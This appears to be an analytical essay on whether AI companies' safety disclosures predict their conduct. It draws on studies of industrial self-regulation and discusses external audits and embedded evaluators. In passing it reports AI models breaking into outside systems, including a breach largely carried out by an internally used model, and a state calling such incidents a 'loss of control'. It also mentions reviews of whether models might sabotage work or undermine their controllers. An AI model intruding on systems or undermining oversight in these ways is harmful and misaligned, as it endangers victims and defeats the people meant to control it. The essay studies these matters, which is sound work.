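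Meta's record on restraint is short and mixed. Mark Zuckerberg, its chief executive, said in September that Meta had delayed a Muse model over safety and security concerns, but he suggested that the industry as a whole didn't need to slow down. In August, Meta confirmed its break-in on the same day that it released a more capable version of the model responsible. SiliconANGLE notes that Meta was still investigating at the time. The new version may have been safe, but Meta evidently decided that its inquiry was no reason to change the launch date, whereas Anthropic had stopped its tests on the day it found signs of trouble.

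### Whether the grades predicted any of this

Anthropic had the best grades and, of the five companies, the best 2026 record on disclosure and probably on restraint. Below Anthropic, whether grades predicted conduct depends on which index is used. Among the four companies with known incidents, Anthropic and OpenAI had the highest Safety Index grades for information sharing, and the Guardian credited both with disclosing voluntarily. Google and Meta had lower grades, and both waited for the press. The Transparency Index ranked Google second and OpenAI third, which doesn't match how the two companies handled disclosure.

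Even the match is weak evidence. If the grades had nothing to do with which two of the four companies volunteered, the two with the highest grades would still have been the ones to volunteer one time in six. There are also two sets of grades and several measures of conduct to compare, so some pair of rankings will probably agree by chance.

xAI had the lowest Transparency Index score, and it isn't in the table of lags at all. Its models may never have broken into anything. It may also not have searched as OpenAI and Anthropic did, or it may have found something and said nothing. As in Dye's model, outsiders can learn little from its silence. Anyone who simply counted admitted incidents would rank xAI above Anthropic.

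The same problem affects comparisons of how much restraint companies showed. Anthropic and OpenAI had the models that most needed to be withheld, so they had more chances to look responsible. Meta's models were less capable. According to SiliconANGLE, the one it released in August scored almost 6 points below the mid-range edition of OpenAI's flagship on a test of long programming tasks. A company in that position has fewer dangerous models to withhold, and it would fall further behind if it waited.

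Legal duties may explain some of the candour, although they were patchy. California's SB 53 requires large developers to report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, but it defines these mostly in terms of deaths, injuries and catastrophic risks, so these break-ins may not have qualified. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* points out that Europe's reporting rules may not cover the model that carried out most of the breach, because OpenAI used it only internally. Laws against computer intrusion were a more immediate worry. Australia's government set up a task force to consider whether OpenAI had committed an offence, and a lawyer who foresaw that could have advised OpenAI either to confess early or to check every fact before publishing anything.

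A company that plans to sell shares to the public has another reason to be frank, because it must tell investors about serious risks and can be sued for hiding one. This gives careful and opportunistic companies the same incentive to disclose. A planned sale also makes a reputation for safety more valuable for a while, and in the earlier examples an opportunistic company has the most reason to protect its reputation at such times.

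Senator Bernie Sanders demanded that OpenAI and Anthropic pause development after their disclosures, and state attorneys general pursued OpenAI. President Trump rejected limits on AI because he was more worried about losing America's lead over China. The companies that had made disclosures received most of the demands and subpoenas that summer, while Google, which had not, received none until September.

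## What voluntary disclosure predicted in older industries

The 2026 record covers a few AI companies over a few months, and the companies supplied most of the facts themselves. Researchers who study factories have better data. Since 1987, American plants that handle large amounts of listed toxic chemicals have had to report how much they release, whatever their owners choose to say in public, so researchers can compare what companies promised or disclosed with what their plants did. Some studies find that more forthcoming companies behaved better, and others that they behaved worse.

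### The chemical industry's promise

In 1984 a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The share of Americans with a good opinion of the chemical industry fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990. The industry's main trade association responded in 1989 with a programme called Responsible Care, whose members promised to follow more than 100 management practices for preventing pollution, preparing for emergencies and the like. Each company set its own targets and graded its own progress. One of the association's board members called its approach to enforcement a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could expel members that persistently fell short, but it never had.

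King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, followed 3,606 plants belonging to about 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996. They weighted each plant's chemical releases by toxicity and compared the result with what they would expect from a plant of the same size in the same line of business. Companies that polluted more than was typical for their sector were more likely to be members of the programme. Once it began, members also improved more slowly than non-members, by 0.045 a year on the researchers' scale, or about a ninth of the usual spread between companies.

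After 1989, the yearly rate at which non-members cut their total emissions rose by about 11 percentage points, compared with about 2 for members. King and Lenox suggest that the programme may have shifted public attention to companies outside it.

The gap in relative improvement was no longer statistically significant when each company was compared with itself, before and after it joined or left. Few companies joined or left in those years, so this was a weak test. The evidence that membership didn't help is therefore stronger than the evidence that it hurt. Members may also have reported their releases more carefully, which would make them look dirtier than they were.

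Membership in Responsible Care was a poor signal in any case, because the trade association required every company in it to take part, including any that joined for the lobbying.

The programme looks better on accidents. In two studies from 2013, *Does Industry Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?* and *Testing the Effects of Self-Regulation on Industrial Accidents*, the economists Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger examined roughly 3,000 plants between 1988 and 2001. They estimated that Responsible Care raised toxic pollution at members' plants by about 16% but cut accidents by about two-thirds. Both estimates rely on hard-to-test assumptions to separate the programme's effect from differences between the companies that joined and those that didn't. If both are right, one explanation is that companies may keep promises better when breaking them would hurt the company itself. An explosion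 destroys the company's own plant, while slow pollution mostly harms other people.

### Writing about pollution

Companies also choose how much to write about the environment. Patten (2002), in *The relation between environmental performance and environmental disclosure*, compared what 131 American companies wrote about it in their 1990 annual reports with the toxic chemicals they had released in 1988. Companies that released more for their size wrote more, even after he controlled for company size and industry. A likely reason is that heavy polluters had more critics to answer.

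His study is weak evidence about whether disclosure predicts behavior because the releases came before the reports. It suggests that a bad record leads companies to write more, but it doesn't test whether companies that write more go on to behave worse. Annual reports also mix voluntary statements with information the law requires.

In *Revisiting the relation between environmental performance and environmental disclosure*, Clarkson, Li and colleagues (2008) studied only voluntary disclosures, using a sample of 191 American companies in five heavily polluting industries, including chemicals, oil and paper. Companies that released less toxic waste relative to their sales disclosed more, the opposite of what Patten had found.

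The difference may lie in how they counted. They scored each company out of 95, with 79 of the points for "hard" information that a dirty company would struggle to copy. A statement that the company cares about clean rivers is soft. Ten kinds of performance figure, such as toxic releases or water use, could each earn up to six points, one for each of these:

- giving the figure at all;
- comparing it with other companies;
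- comparing it with earlier years;
- comparing it with a target;
- giving it both in total and relative to the company's size;
- breaking it down, for instance by plant.

Google DeepMind reported a score of 0 out of 13 on its newer hacking test, which would earn little more than the point for giving a figure. The other points are for comparisons, and most of what critics said was missing from the Gemini 3 Pro report was of that kind, such as a baseline for the persuasion study and a result under the previous year's standard.

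Clarkson and colleagues measured pollution and disclosure at about the same time, so their study doesn't show what the companies did later. Their result also didn't hold in another study, of 51 Australian companies. *Environmental Reporting and its Relation to Corporate Environmental Performance* (2011), by Peter Clarkson and two other colleagues, found that the heavier polluters disclosed more, including more of the hard information. Evidently, dirty companies also publish information that is difficult to fake. A company under enough pressure may publish accurate figures even when they are unflattering.

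In *Measuring Corporate Environmental Performance*, Delmas and Doctori Blass studied 15 chemical companies and found that those with the most advanced reporting and environmental management tended to have higher toxic releases and worse records of obeying the law. A company's grade can therefore depend heavily on whether the grader counts reporting or results. Fifteen companies are too few to establish a general rule, but there are even fewer AI companies whose openness and conduct can be usefully compared.

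### The Business Roundtable's statement

In August 2019 the Business Roundtable, a group of chief executives of large American companies, declared that companies should serve workers, suppliers, communities and the environment as well as shareholders. The first 181 signatories included the heads of many of the country's best-known companies. Signing required little, and almost none of the signatories asked their boards for approval first.

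Raghunandan and Rajgopal (2023), in *Do Socially Responsible Firms Walk the Talk?*, compared 141 of those signatories with 3,961 other listed companies, weighted to resemble them in size, profits, growth and other respects. They looked up violations of federal law in 2018 and 2020, the years before and after the signing. Signatories were 21.2 percentage points more likely to have had a violation in a given year. Since 54% of the weighted sample had one, the rates were roughly 65% for signatories and 44% for the rest. The gap was 14 points for labour violations and 11 for environmental ones. Signatories didn't improve relative to the others after signing.

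Recorded violations depend on where inspectors look, and well-known companies may attract more inspections and complaints than lesser-known ones of the same size. The pandemic also made 2020 an odd year to study, although the results were similar when the researchers included 2017 and 2021. The comparison is still strong evidence against the idea that the companies that signed were unusually responsible.

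The signatories nevertheless score higher on commercial ratings of companies' environmental and social records. Raghunandan and Rajgopal cite research finding that these ratings track how much a company discloses, not whether it obeys the law. Checking the statement against the ratings would therefore only compare one set of disclosures with another.

Dammann and Lawrence (2024) reach a more favorable conclusion about the same statement. They found signatories scored better on one of these ratings, which is weak support for the reason just given. Their other result is more interesting because it concerns a potentially expensive decision. After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, signatories were slightly more likely than other listed companies to end their business in Russia. A company with a valuable brand in America might have left to protect it, so the decision isn't clear evidence of conscience.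 But the 2019 signatures would still have predicted which companies would leave slightly better than chance.

Shiva Rajgopal thinks there is little point in commitments that nobody can enforce. He told Columbia Business School that until someone can, the best remaining check is customers, who boycotted Nike when they learned of child labour in its supply chain. This check works only if customers find out what a company is doing.

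### Companies that report themselves

The US Environmental Protection Agency reduces fines for companies that discover their own violations, report them promptly and correct them. A company that uses this policy gives the regulator specific evidence against itself, which is much riskier than signing a statement of values.

*Coming Clean and Cleaning Up* (Toffel and Short, 2011) compared plants that reported themselves in this way with similar plants that didn't. The plants that reported themselves and committed to policing their own operations later obeyed the law better and polluted less. Regulators also began inspecting them less often, which would by itself reduce recorded violations, so the fall in pollution is the more convincing result.

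The study can't establish that reporting made the plants improve, because a plant that hires a more careful manager might start reporting problems and cut its pollution in the same year. But this hardly matters to an observer who only wants a forecast. If self-reporting is a sign that a careful manager has arrived, it does what the people Wiblin described hope a model card will do.

In a 2008 version of the study, Toffel and Short measured how often abnormal events released toxic pollution. These events became less frequent at self-reporting plants with clean past records, but the researchers found no such improvement at those with a history of violations. Self-reporting was therefore most reliable for companies that inspectors already had some reason to trust.

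Companies also choose which failures to disclose. In *Big Field, Small Potatoes*, Pfaff and Sanchirico (2004) compared the violations that companies reported under the EPA's policy with those that the agency found through ordinary enforcement. The typical self-reported violation was relatively minor, and more likely to concern paperwork than emissions. Companies may have had few serious violations to report, or they may have disclosed small ones and kept quiet about the rest, as Sobel's opportunist would. Anthropic's admission in 2024 that it had finished some tests three days late is a similar disclosure. It shows that the company checks its own compliance, but it is little evidence of whether the company would report a failure that could stop a release.

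*Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic* (Short and Toffel, 2010) examined when companies carry out promises to police themselves. It studied American industrial plants subject to the Clean Air Act between 1993 and 2003. Plants were more likely to follow through if regulators watched them and their competitors closely. They were less likely to do so if they had promised under an explicit threat of punishment or had a poor record of obeying the law.

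Inspection and threats may affect companies differently, which would explain these results. Regular inspection makes empty promises risky for every company, including competitors who might otherwise gain by cheating, while an explicit threat gives companies a reason to promise something even if they don't intend to change. But inspectors don't choose plants at random, so closely watched plants may have kept their promises because they differed in other ways.

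### Volkswagen

On 18 September 2015 the EPA accused Volkswagen of fitting diesel cars with software that detected official emissions tests. The software turned the pollution controls fully on during the test and down on the road, where the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. Volkswagen soon said that about 11 million cars worldwide had such software. Earlier that month Volkswagen had ranked as the most sustainable carmaker in the Dow Jones Sustainability Index, which relies heavily on a questionnaire that companies fill in. The index removed the company within weeks.

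Volkswagen's decision to cheat resembles the decision the hypothetical AI company faces with a dangerous model. Volkswagen wanted to sell diesel cars in America, but its engineers couldn't design an engine that met the new emissions limits there and still appealed to buyers. Being honest would have meant delaying or abandoning an important product. The company's public commitment to clean cars didn't predict the cheating, and a reader of its sustainability reports would have been badly misled.

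This one case can't show whether sustainability ratings are useful, however, since people remember it only because it went so wrong. Suppose a rating agency gives top marks to 20 companies out of 100. One of the 20 later commits a serious fraud, and so do 12 of the other 80. The fraud rate is then 5% among companies with top marks and 15% among the rest, so the ratings are quite informative. But someone who heard only about the one fraud among the top 20 would conclude that the ratings were worthless.

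The lesson depends on which company one looks at. BMW had led the same index for most of the previous decade, and the West Virginia University researchers whose road tests exposed Volkswagen's emissions found that the BMW they tested mostly stayed within the limit.

Volkswagen's cars had passed official laboratory tests for years because their software could recognise the test conditions. The university's researchers instead drove the cars on ordinary roads with measuring equipment in the back, and in 2014 they published results that contradicted Volkswagen's figures. Volkswagen blamed technical faults for more than a year. It admitted the truth only when it risked losing a year's sales, after American regulators made it clear that they wouldn't approve its 2016 diesel models without a proper explanation.

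### When disclosure and conduct went together

Nuclear power offers a better model of self-regulation than the chemical industry. After the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, American utilities set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations to inspect one another's plants. King and Lenox describe how the institute twice gave its assessment of a plant to the federal regulator, which in one case ordered a shutdown. They cite the political scientist Joseph Rees, who judged the institute highly successful at reducing the risk of accidents. His evidence is a detailed history of a single industry in which every operator took part, so he could not compare members with non-members.

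The table sets the nuclear institute beside the main cases above.

| What companies did | Could outsiders check it? | Who inspected? | What happened to those that fell short? | Did it go with better conduct? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joined Responsible Care, up to 1996 | Hardly, since companies set their own targets | Companies graded themselves | Nobody had been expelled | Not on pollution, probably on accidents |
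| Signed the Business Roundtable statement | No | Nobody | Nothing | Not on legal violations, slightly on leaving Russia |
| Published hard environmental figures | Largely, against public records | Regulators inspected the plants | Fines for breaking pollution law | In the American study, but not the Australian one |
| Reported their own violations to the EPA | Yes | The EPA | Fines, with reductions for owning up | Yes, at plants with clean records |
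| Joined the nuclear institute | By their peers and the regulator | Both | The regulator could shut the plant | Probably |

Voluntary disclosure and promises worked best where other people could check the content, a regulator inspected, and companies that fell short lost something. Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* similarly describes effective programmes as having pressure from campaigners or the threat of government regulation, along with clear, impartial evaluation, often by third parties. The chemical industry eventually moved in this direction. Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002) reported that by 2002 the defenders of Responsible Care could point to a new management system and a mandatory security programme with outside verification.

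It is hard to say how much each condition contributes, because they tend to occur together and no study changed one while leaving the others alone. Checkable figures weren't enough in Australia, and inspection failed for years at Volkswagen because the company knew what the inspectors would do. Short and Toffel offer the most direct evidence for a single condition, inspection, since the plants they studied were all subject to the same law but the amount of inspection varied.

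A less encouraging reading of the table is that companies may have matched their disclosures because of regulators. Where regulators inspect and punish, even an opportunistic company has good reason to behave, so its disclosures may be poor evidence of its character. They can still help forecast its conduct, as long as the regulator is still there, and strong enough, when the stakes rise.

### How AI companies compare

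Outsiders can check what a model card says about a released model's everyday behaviour, but they have no public record, like the one for toxic releases, to check the rest of the card against. Researchers caught Volkswagen by renting or borrowing cars and driving them, but outsiders can't test a model that a company keeps for its own use.

Inspection is even patchier. The UK's AI Security Institute tests some models, but by agreement with the companies, and California and New York don't routinely send anyone to verify the reports they collect. The European code's access provisions come closest to the EPA's power to inspect a factory. Most AI disclosure so far has therefore resembled the early years of Responsible Care, with companies choosing their own tests and largely judging their own results.

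The penalties are weak as well. Companies that signed the Seoul commitments but had no safety framework stayed on the list of signatories. If the small American fines work at all, they will deter ordinary lapses by companies that expect more inspections, as the EPA's fines do. Europe's larger fines might do more. A regulator that could withhold approval of a model, as American regulators could with Volkswagen's cars, would have much more influence over a company about to launch one.

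Some AI companies meet one condition from the EPA studies. Anthropic and OpenAI both reported incidents in 2026 that the victims hadn't noticed, which is more like a plant reporting its own violation than a company signing a statement of values. In the 2008 study, though, such reports predicted better conduct only at plants with clean records from years of inspections. AI companies have no comparable inspection record, so an outsider can't tell whether they resemble those plants.

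The most serious weakness in the comparison is that the researchers measured toxic releases and safety violations, which are routine. A chemical company's annual figures reflect thousands of small decisions about maintenance, training and filters. Even the penalties are small, with a median of less than $10,000 for breaking workplace safety rules. The hypothetical AI company makes one decision, which could cost billions of dollars. A good record on routine matters shows that a company is well run, but a well-run AI company could still release the model.

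None of the large studies includes enough decisions of that size to test whether disclosure predicts them. The closest example is the decision to leave Russia, where the effect was slight. The accident study covers rare and serious events, but safe plants avoid accidents mostly through years of routine care, which rarely requires a single enormous sacrifice.

Researchers could also compare thousands of plants, but only a handful of companies build the most advanced AI models, and they change leaders, investors and products faster than paper mills do. A weak average tendency among 3,000 plants helps a regulator decide where to send inspectors, but it is much less useful for predicting what one company will do.

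The stakes in the nuclear industry were high enough, but King and Lenox point out that it had few companies and that regulation had reduced competition between them. A utility lost money when it shut a reactor for repairs, but its customers mostly had nowhere else to buy electricity, whereas an AI company's customers can switch to a rival the same day.

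## Evidence that would tell the two views apart

There is no public record of AI companies' conduct like the one for toxic releases, so each side in the argument over model cards can interpret new events to fit what it already believes. Both sides could avoid this by saying beforehand what they expect.

### What each view predicts

If disclosure predicts conduct, companies with better cards should later report incidents sooner, delay risky releases more often and look no worse when outsiders inspect them. If it doesn't, these differences should disappear once researchers control for legal duties, resources and outside pressure. Sobel's model suggests a third possibility, that disclosure predicts conduct only up to a certain level of stakes.

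| What outsiders would look at | Disclosure predicts conduct | It doesn't | It does, up to a point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time taken to report incidents | Shorter at companies with better cards | No difference between similar companies | Shorter for minor incidents only |
| Risky models ready for release | Companies with better cards delay more often | No difference | They delay more often only when waiting is cheap |
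| Internal records | Match the better cards | Contain as many hidden problems as anyone's | Match, except on the most expensive findings |

Comparing companies with good and poor cards could make disclosure look more useful than it is if the comparison ignores company size. Suppose companies with good cards have 20 incidents and report 13 of them within a week, while companies with poor cards also have 20 and report 7. Suppose also that 16 of the incidents in the first group happened at large companies, but only 4 in the second group did. If large companies promptly report three-quarters of their incidents and small ones a quarter, whatever their cards are like, company size explains the whole gap, and knowing the quality of a company's card wouldn't improve the prediction.

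### How many hard cases it would take

Suppose that open companies act well in 80% of hard cases if disclosure predicts conduct, and in 50% if it doesn't. Each good act then multiplies the odds that disclosure predicts conduct by 1.6 (80 divided by 50), and each bad act multiplies them by 0.4 (20 divided by 50). An observer who starts at even odds and sees five good acts ends at about 10 to 1. The odds are about 2.6 to 1 after four good acts and one bad one, and about 0.7 to 1 after three good and two bad.

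Even if disclosure predicts conduct, open companies will act badly in one hard case out of five. They would therefore typically act well in 12 of 15 cases and badly in 3, which gives odds of 18 to 1 in favor of the view that disclosure predicts conduct. If the open companies together face four separate hard cases a year, collecting 15 takes nearly four years, and by then some of the companies will probably have new leaders or face new laws.

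Linked events are weaker evidence than independent ones. OpenAI paused work several times in 2026, mostly in response to similar incidents, and the break-ins by Anthropic's, Meta's and Google's models all involved the same contractor. If five good acts came from only two separate decisions, the odds are 2.6 to 1 instead of 10 to 1.

People also disagree about whether some acts are good, such as Anthropic's restricted release of Mythos. If they misjudge one act in five, five apparently good acts favor one view over the other by less than 5 to 1.

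The 50% is also a guess. If companies with poor cards also act well in 80% of hard cases, five good acts by open companies are no evidence that disclosure predicts anything. Researchers therefore need to track the secretive companies just as closely, although they are the hardest to track.

As in Sobel's model, only cases beyond the suspected limit can show whether disclosure still predicts conduct at higher stakes. Suppose open companies act well in 20% of those cases if there is a limit, and in 80% if there isn't. One good act would then multiply the odds that there is no limit by four, and one bad act would divide them by four. So one well-documented decision worth billions of dollars could be more informative than a dozen small ones, but people want the forecast before that decision is made.

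### Tests that researchers could run

In the comparison of the 2025 grades with what companies did in 2026, nobody had chosen in advance which grades to use or which events to count. Graders could easily fix this weakness by publishing a ranking each January, along with a list of the events that will count, such as a break-in by a company's model or a finished model held back for more than a month. At the end of the year, other people who don't know the grades would judge the companies' conduct. The test would also need a rule for companies like xAI that report no incidents.

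Researchers could also compare a company's disclosures before and after its incentives change. In early November 2026, Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public. Any company has an incentive to be frank before such a sale, so its disclosures afterwards are more revealing. If Anthropic's system cards become less detailed after the sale, its earlier openness probably depended on it. Researchers could look for similar changes when a company gets a new chief executive or a rival takes the lead.

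New laws allow another before-and-after comparison, but a company may improve for other reasons at the same time. Suppose one company's average disclosure lag falls from 40 days to 10 after a law takes effect, while the lag at a company outside the law falls from 40 days to 15. The law probably accounts for only 5 days of the first company's 30-day drop.

Two groups of forecasters could predict whether companies will keep particular promises, one after reading the model cards and the other knowing only each company's size, legal duties and recent news. A common way to score forecasts is to square the gap between the stated probability and the outcome, counting a kept promise as 1 and a broken one as 0, so lower scores are better. Someone who gives an 80% chance to each of ten promises, of which companies keep eight, gets an average of 0.16, while someone who says 50% every time gets 0.25.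 If the group that read the cards doesn't score better, the cards didn't improve the forecasts. Sorting the promises by how much companies would have to give up to keep them would show whether any advantage disappears at higher stakes.

Outside auditors could compare a card with the company's internal records. They would list every safety test the company ran on a model, pick 20 at random and check whether the card reported the results fairly. *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026), by the AI testing group Apollo Research, proposes that outsiders try to verify or disprove a developer's specific safety claims and report publicly. A claim such as "the model is acceptably safe" would be too vague to test this way, so companies would have to write more precise ones.

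Auditors could also record how often safety staff object to a launch, how often the company accepts their objections, and how long a delay each objection would cause. Model cards don't contain this information. Shah told 80,000 Hours that his team at Google DeepMind advises on launches but has no veto. If he thinks something is wrong, he tells his manager, who can recommend against the launch, but Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, can overrule them. If a company accepted nine objections that each caused a week's delay and rejected the only one that would have caused a three-month delay, outsiders would have good reason to doubt that its ordinary caution would last.

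### What METR found at Anthropic

Shah favours outside auditors because he thinks good judgements about AI depend on many details. He wants a few people without the biases of company staff to spend a long time on those details. Unlike a rule written in advance, an auditor can respond to what the company is doing.

METR has come closest to filling this role, and it takes no payment for the work, according to its *Featured Research*. It first reviewed one of Anthropic's risk reports in October 2025, using unpublished documents, written answers and interviews with key employees. In March 2026, it reviewed an unredacted report on whether Claude Opus 4.6 might sabotage people's work, and found that Anthropic had generally presented the evidence clearly (METR, 2026).

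METR (2026) was less satisfied that May, concluding that Anthropic's February risk report didn't adequately support its conclusion about AI speeding up AI research. Anthropic had relied partly on a staff survey, which METR thought was weak evidence because of its sample size and the way Anthropic framed it. METR also had access to Anthropic's internal review of the report, some results from internal monitoring, and five passages missing from the public version. Anthropic kept inviting METR back when it could have looked for a more lenient reviewer, which is modest evidence of candour.

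A later disagreement comes closer to a high-stakes test. *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, by Luisa Rodriguez, describes the threshold at issue as the point at which Anthropic's AI speeds up research enough to fit two years of progress into one. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, or AI building better AI.) By then, Anthropic plans to have made its models much harder to steal and to be monitoring everything that happens inside its AI development. Admitting that it had reached the threshold could therefore be expensive. In August 2026, Anthropic said it didn't believe it had.

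METR spent 11 weeks examining that claim and published its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* on 5 November 2026. It agreed that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought the models could plausibly have crossed the company's early warning threshold already. METR estimated that by October Anthropic was improving its AI about twice as fast as a year earlier, though the figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. It attributed about 80% of the speed-up to Anthropic's use of AI in its own research.

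Within days, Anthropic published a card for Claude Mythos 5.2 and again decided that the model hadn't crossed the threshold. Mowshowitz argues in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* that Anthropic couldn't say this with confidence after METR's findings. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, he also quotes Ajeya Cotra of METR, who read her colleagues' report and Anthropic's policy and thinks the company appears to have crossed the threshold already.

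METR's range includes values on both sides of 2, so people could honestly disagree. Still, Anthropic resolved the uncertainty in the way that caused it the least trouble. A company whose openness has a limit might welcome auditors and admit small failures but give itself the benefit of the doubt when an unfavorable answer would have serious consequences for it, though a careful company that sincerely doubted METR's estimate would act the same way. Anthropic did let METR publish a conclusion that contradicted its own, and outsiders would otherwise have had little idea that the question was so close.

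However, readers can't examine most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed it, though METR could share its main conclusions about risk freely. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, accepted that this makes METR's work harder to check. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) quotes him as saying that the details were commercially sensitive and might help other developers go faster. His second reason is a good one if METR is right about the danger of speed. Readers have to rely on METR's judgement, which is better than relying on Anthropic's alone.

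The phrase "METR reviewed it" can also mean much less work than this. Before Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 in September, METR (2026) tested the model for 10 business days and said it wasn't verifying compliance with any threshold in Anthropic's policies. Anthropic could edit the summary, though METR approved the final text. The following month, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relied only on Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication but made no redactions.

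Most of these reviews cover one company, so they can't show whether companies with better cards also do better in reviews. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) has a more useful design for this, because METR assessed the risk from AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI during the same month. If METR repeated this every year, with similar access at each company, researchers could compare its findings with the companies' disclosure grades. All four companies agreed to take part despite their very different grades, so agreeing to an inspection doesn't by itself distinguish them.

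### The evaluators companies agreed to embed

Testing a finished model reveals little about how a company used it during development. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests couldn't have caught the Hugging Face incident, because the problem arose much earlier. In September 2026 Anthropic promised to let independent evaluators work inside the company with access like an employee's, and Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same.

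By mid-October Anthropic had begun giving a METR team that access, according to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). The 11-week assessment was a separate project that started earlier, so it doesn't show what the new arrangement can produce.

Anthropic's first embedded evaluator was the consulting firm Accenture. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic pays for Accenture's work directly and that the two already run a joint business group. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the companies they assess. Readers often can't check for such ties. Staufer and colleagues examined 20 evaluation reports, of which 12 described the evaluators' expertise but only 3 described their background.

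OpenAI named its first four assessors on 16 November: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce (a nonprofit that studies how AI models behave) and Goodfire (a company that analyses their inner workings) (OpenAI, *Our first phase of embedded assessments*). Six people from Apollo will spend four months at OpenAI, according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). They will examine whether training encourages models to undermine the people who control them, and whether OpenAI could detect it.

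OpenAI hasn't yet given these assessors what Altman promised. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that its access is "not comparable" to an employee's. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, as saying that none of the assessors can see the company's internal Slack messages and only two groups seem able to talk to employees. OpenAI chooses which employees Apollo may interview, although Apollo can suggest others. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded assessments exist yet and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors.

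Some of the terms protect the assessors. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence, but not just because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo can tell readers how the removals affect its conclusions. Transluce will publish a list of the access it requested and what OpenAI refused. Outsiders could use that list as evidence of the company's conduct even if the assessment finds nothing alarming.

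Other terms could keep important facts from the public. Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, though it will give its full findings to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. An internal model carried out most of the Hugging Face breach, so a finding about a similar breach could go to the committee without ever becoming public. Apollo can't publish what it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may disclose the refusal.

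Employees may also be afraid to talk. OpenAI dismissed three people in October, saying they had broken its rules on sensitive information. Two of them believe they were dismissed for how they communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputes, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). Even if OpenAI is right, the dismissals could make other staff more cautious, and auditors depend on staff to tell them where to look.

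Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the programme because OpenAI chose credible partners though nobody forced it to, but he thinks it falls short of Altman's pledge. A forecaster who had asked in September whether each company would give evaluators employee-like access by December could now record a yes for Anthropic, based on its own description, and a no for OpenAI. These results fit the companies' grades for openness, but they are only two cases, and the promise is fairly easy to keep. OpenAI also plans a second assessment with Transluce in early 2027, with broader access, which forecasters can score too.

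As of December 2026, OpenAI's programme has produced agreements but very little evidence. Transluce began its six weeks of work only this month, and Apollo can't finish its four months before mid-March. Their reports may show how OpenAI treats evidence of danger when its assessors are present, but not whether it would keep them if a finding threatened a major release, since it controls their access. If OpenAI shut them out at that point, outsiders would have a strong warning, though perhaps too late to be useful.

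### Scorecards and compulsory audits

Shah hopes a scorecard such as AI Lab Watch could start a race among companies to advertise themselves as the safest. He says the scorecard would need to be more robust for that to happen, and companies would have to accept it as legitimate. He told 80,000 Hours that he believes at least some of its conclusions, which he can't say of most scorecards, but he isn't sure it serves a useful function yet. If a company leaves out its worst result, Stein-Perlman can mark it down for the gap but can't know what the result was. A company competing for a high grade would also have more reason to leave out its worst result.

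Stein-Perlman's AI Lab Watch also keeps a list of companies' commitments, separate from its scorecard, that forecasters could use immediately. He argues that when a safety measure would be expensive and ineffective for one company alone, the company should promise to act if it is assured that all the other leading companies will too, and explain what would count as assurance. Such promises would be good tests of character because a company whose rivals had all agreed to stop could not use them as an excuse for continuing, whereas Anthropic could point to its rivals to defend withdrawing its pledge to pause.

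Wiblin compared the oversight AI needs with the work of central banks. The Federal Reserve and the Bank of England employ expensive experts who monitor banks' books and constantly talk to the banks about emerging risks, while most of the public understands only that a financial crisis would be terrible. Shah said this was "almost exactly the kind of model" he would want. A supervisor with legal powers could keep inspecting an AI company that wanted it to leave, which no voluntary evaluator can do.

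Compulsory audits have barely begun, and the Illinois law that requires them doesn't take effect until January 2027. As with model cards, a company's agreement to an audit is no evidence of its character once the law requires one. Auditors could still compare the company's records with its model cards, and their presence might improve its behaviour. But a clean audit in an ordinary year wouldn't show what the company would do if obeying the law cost it billions.

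Lawsuits may reveal more, because courts can order a company to hand over records it would not show an auditor. California sued OpenAI in November, and ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that the state's attorney general described the Hugging Face attack as one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control". The state hasn't proved this, and OpenAI may already have disclosed some of the 80. If the court papers show when OpenAI learned of each incident, researchers could compare the incidents it disclosed with those it kept to itself, much as Pfaff and Sanchirico did for pollution violations.
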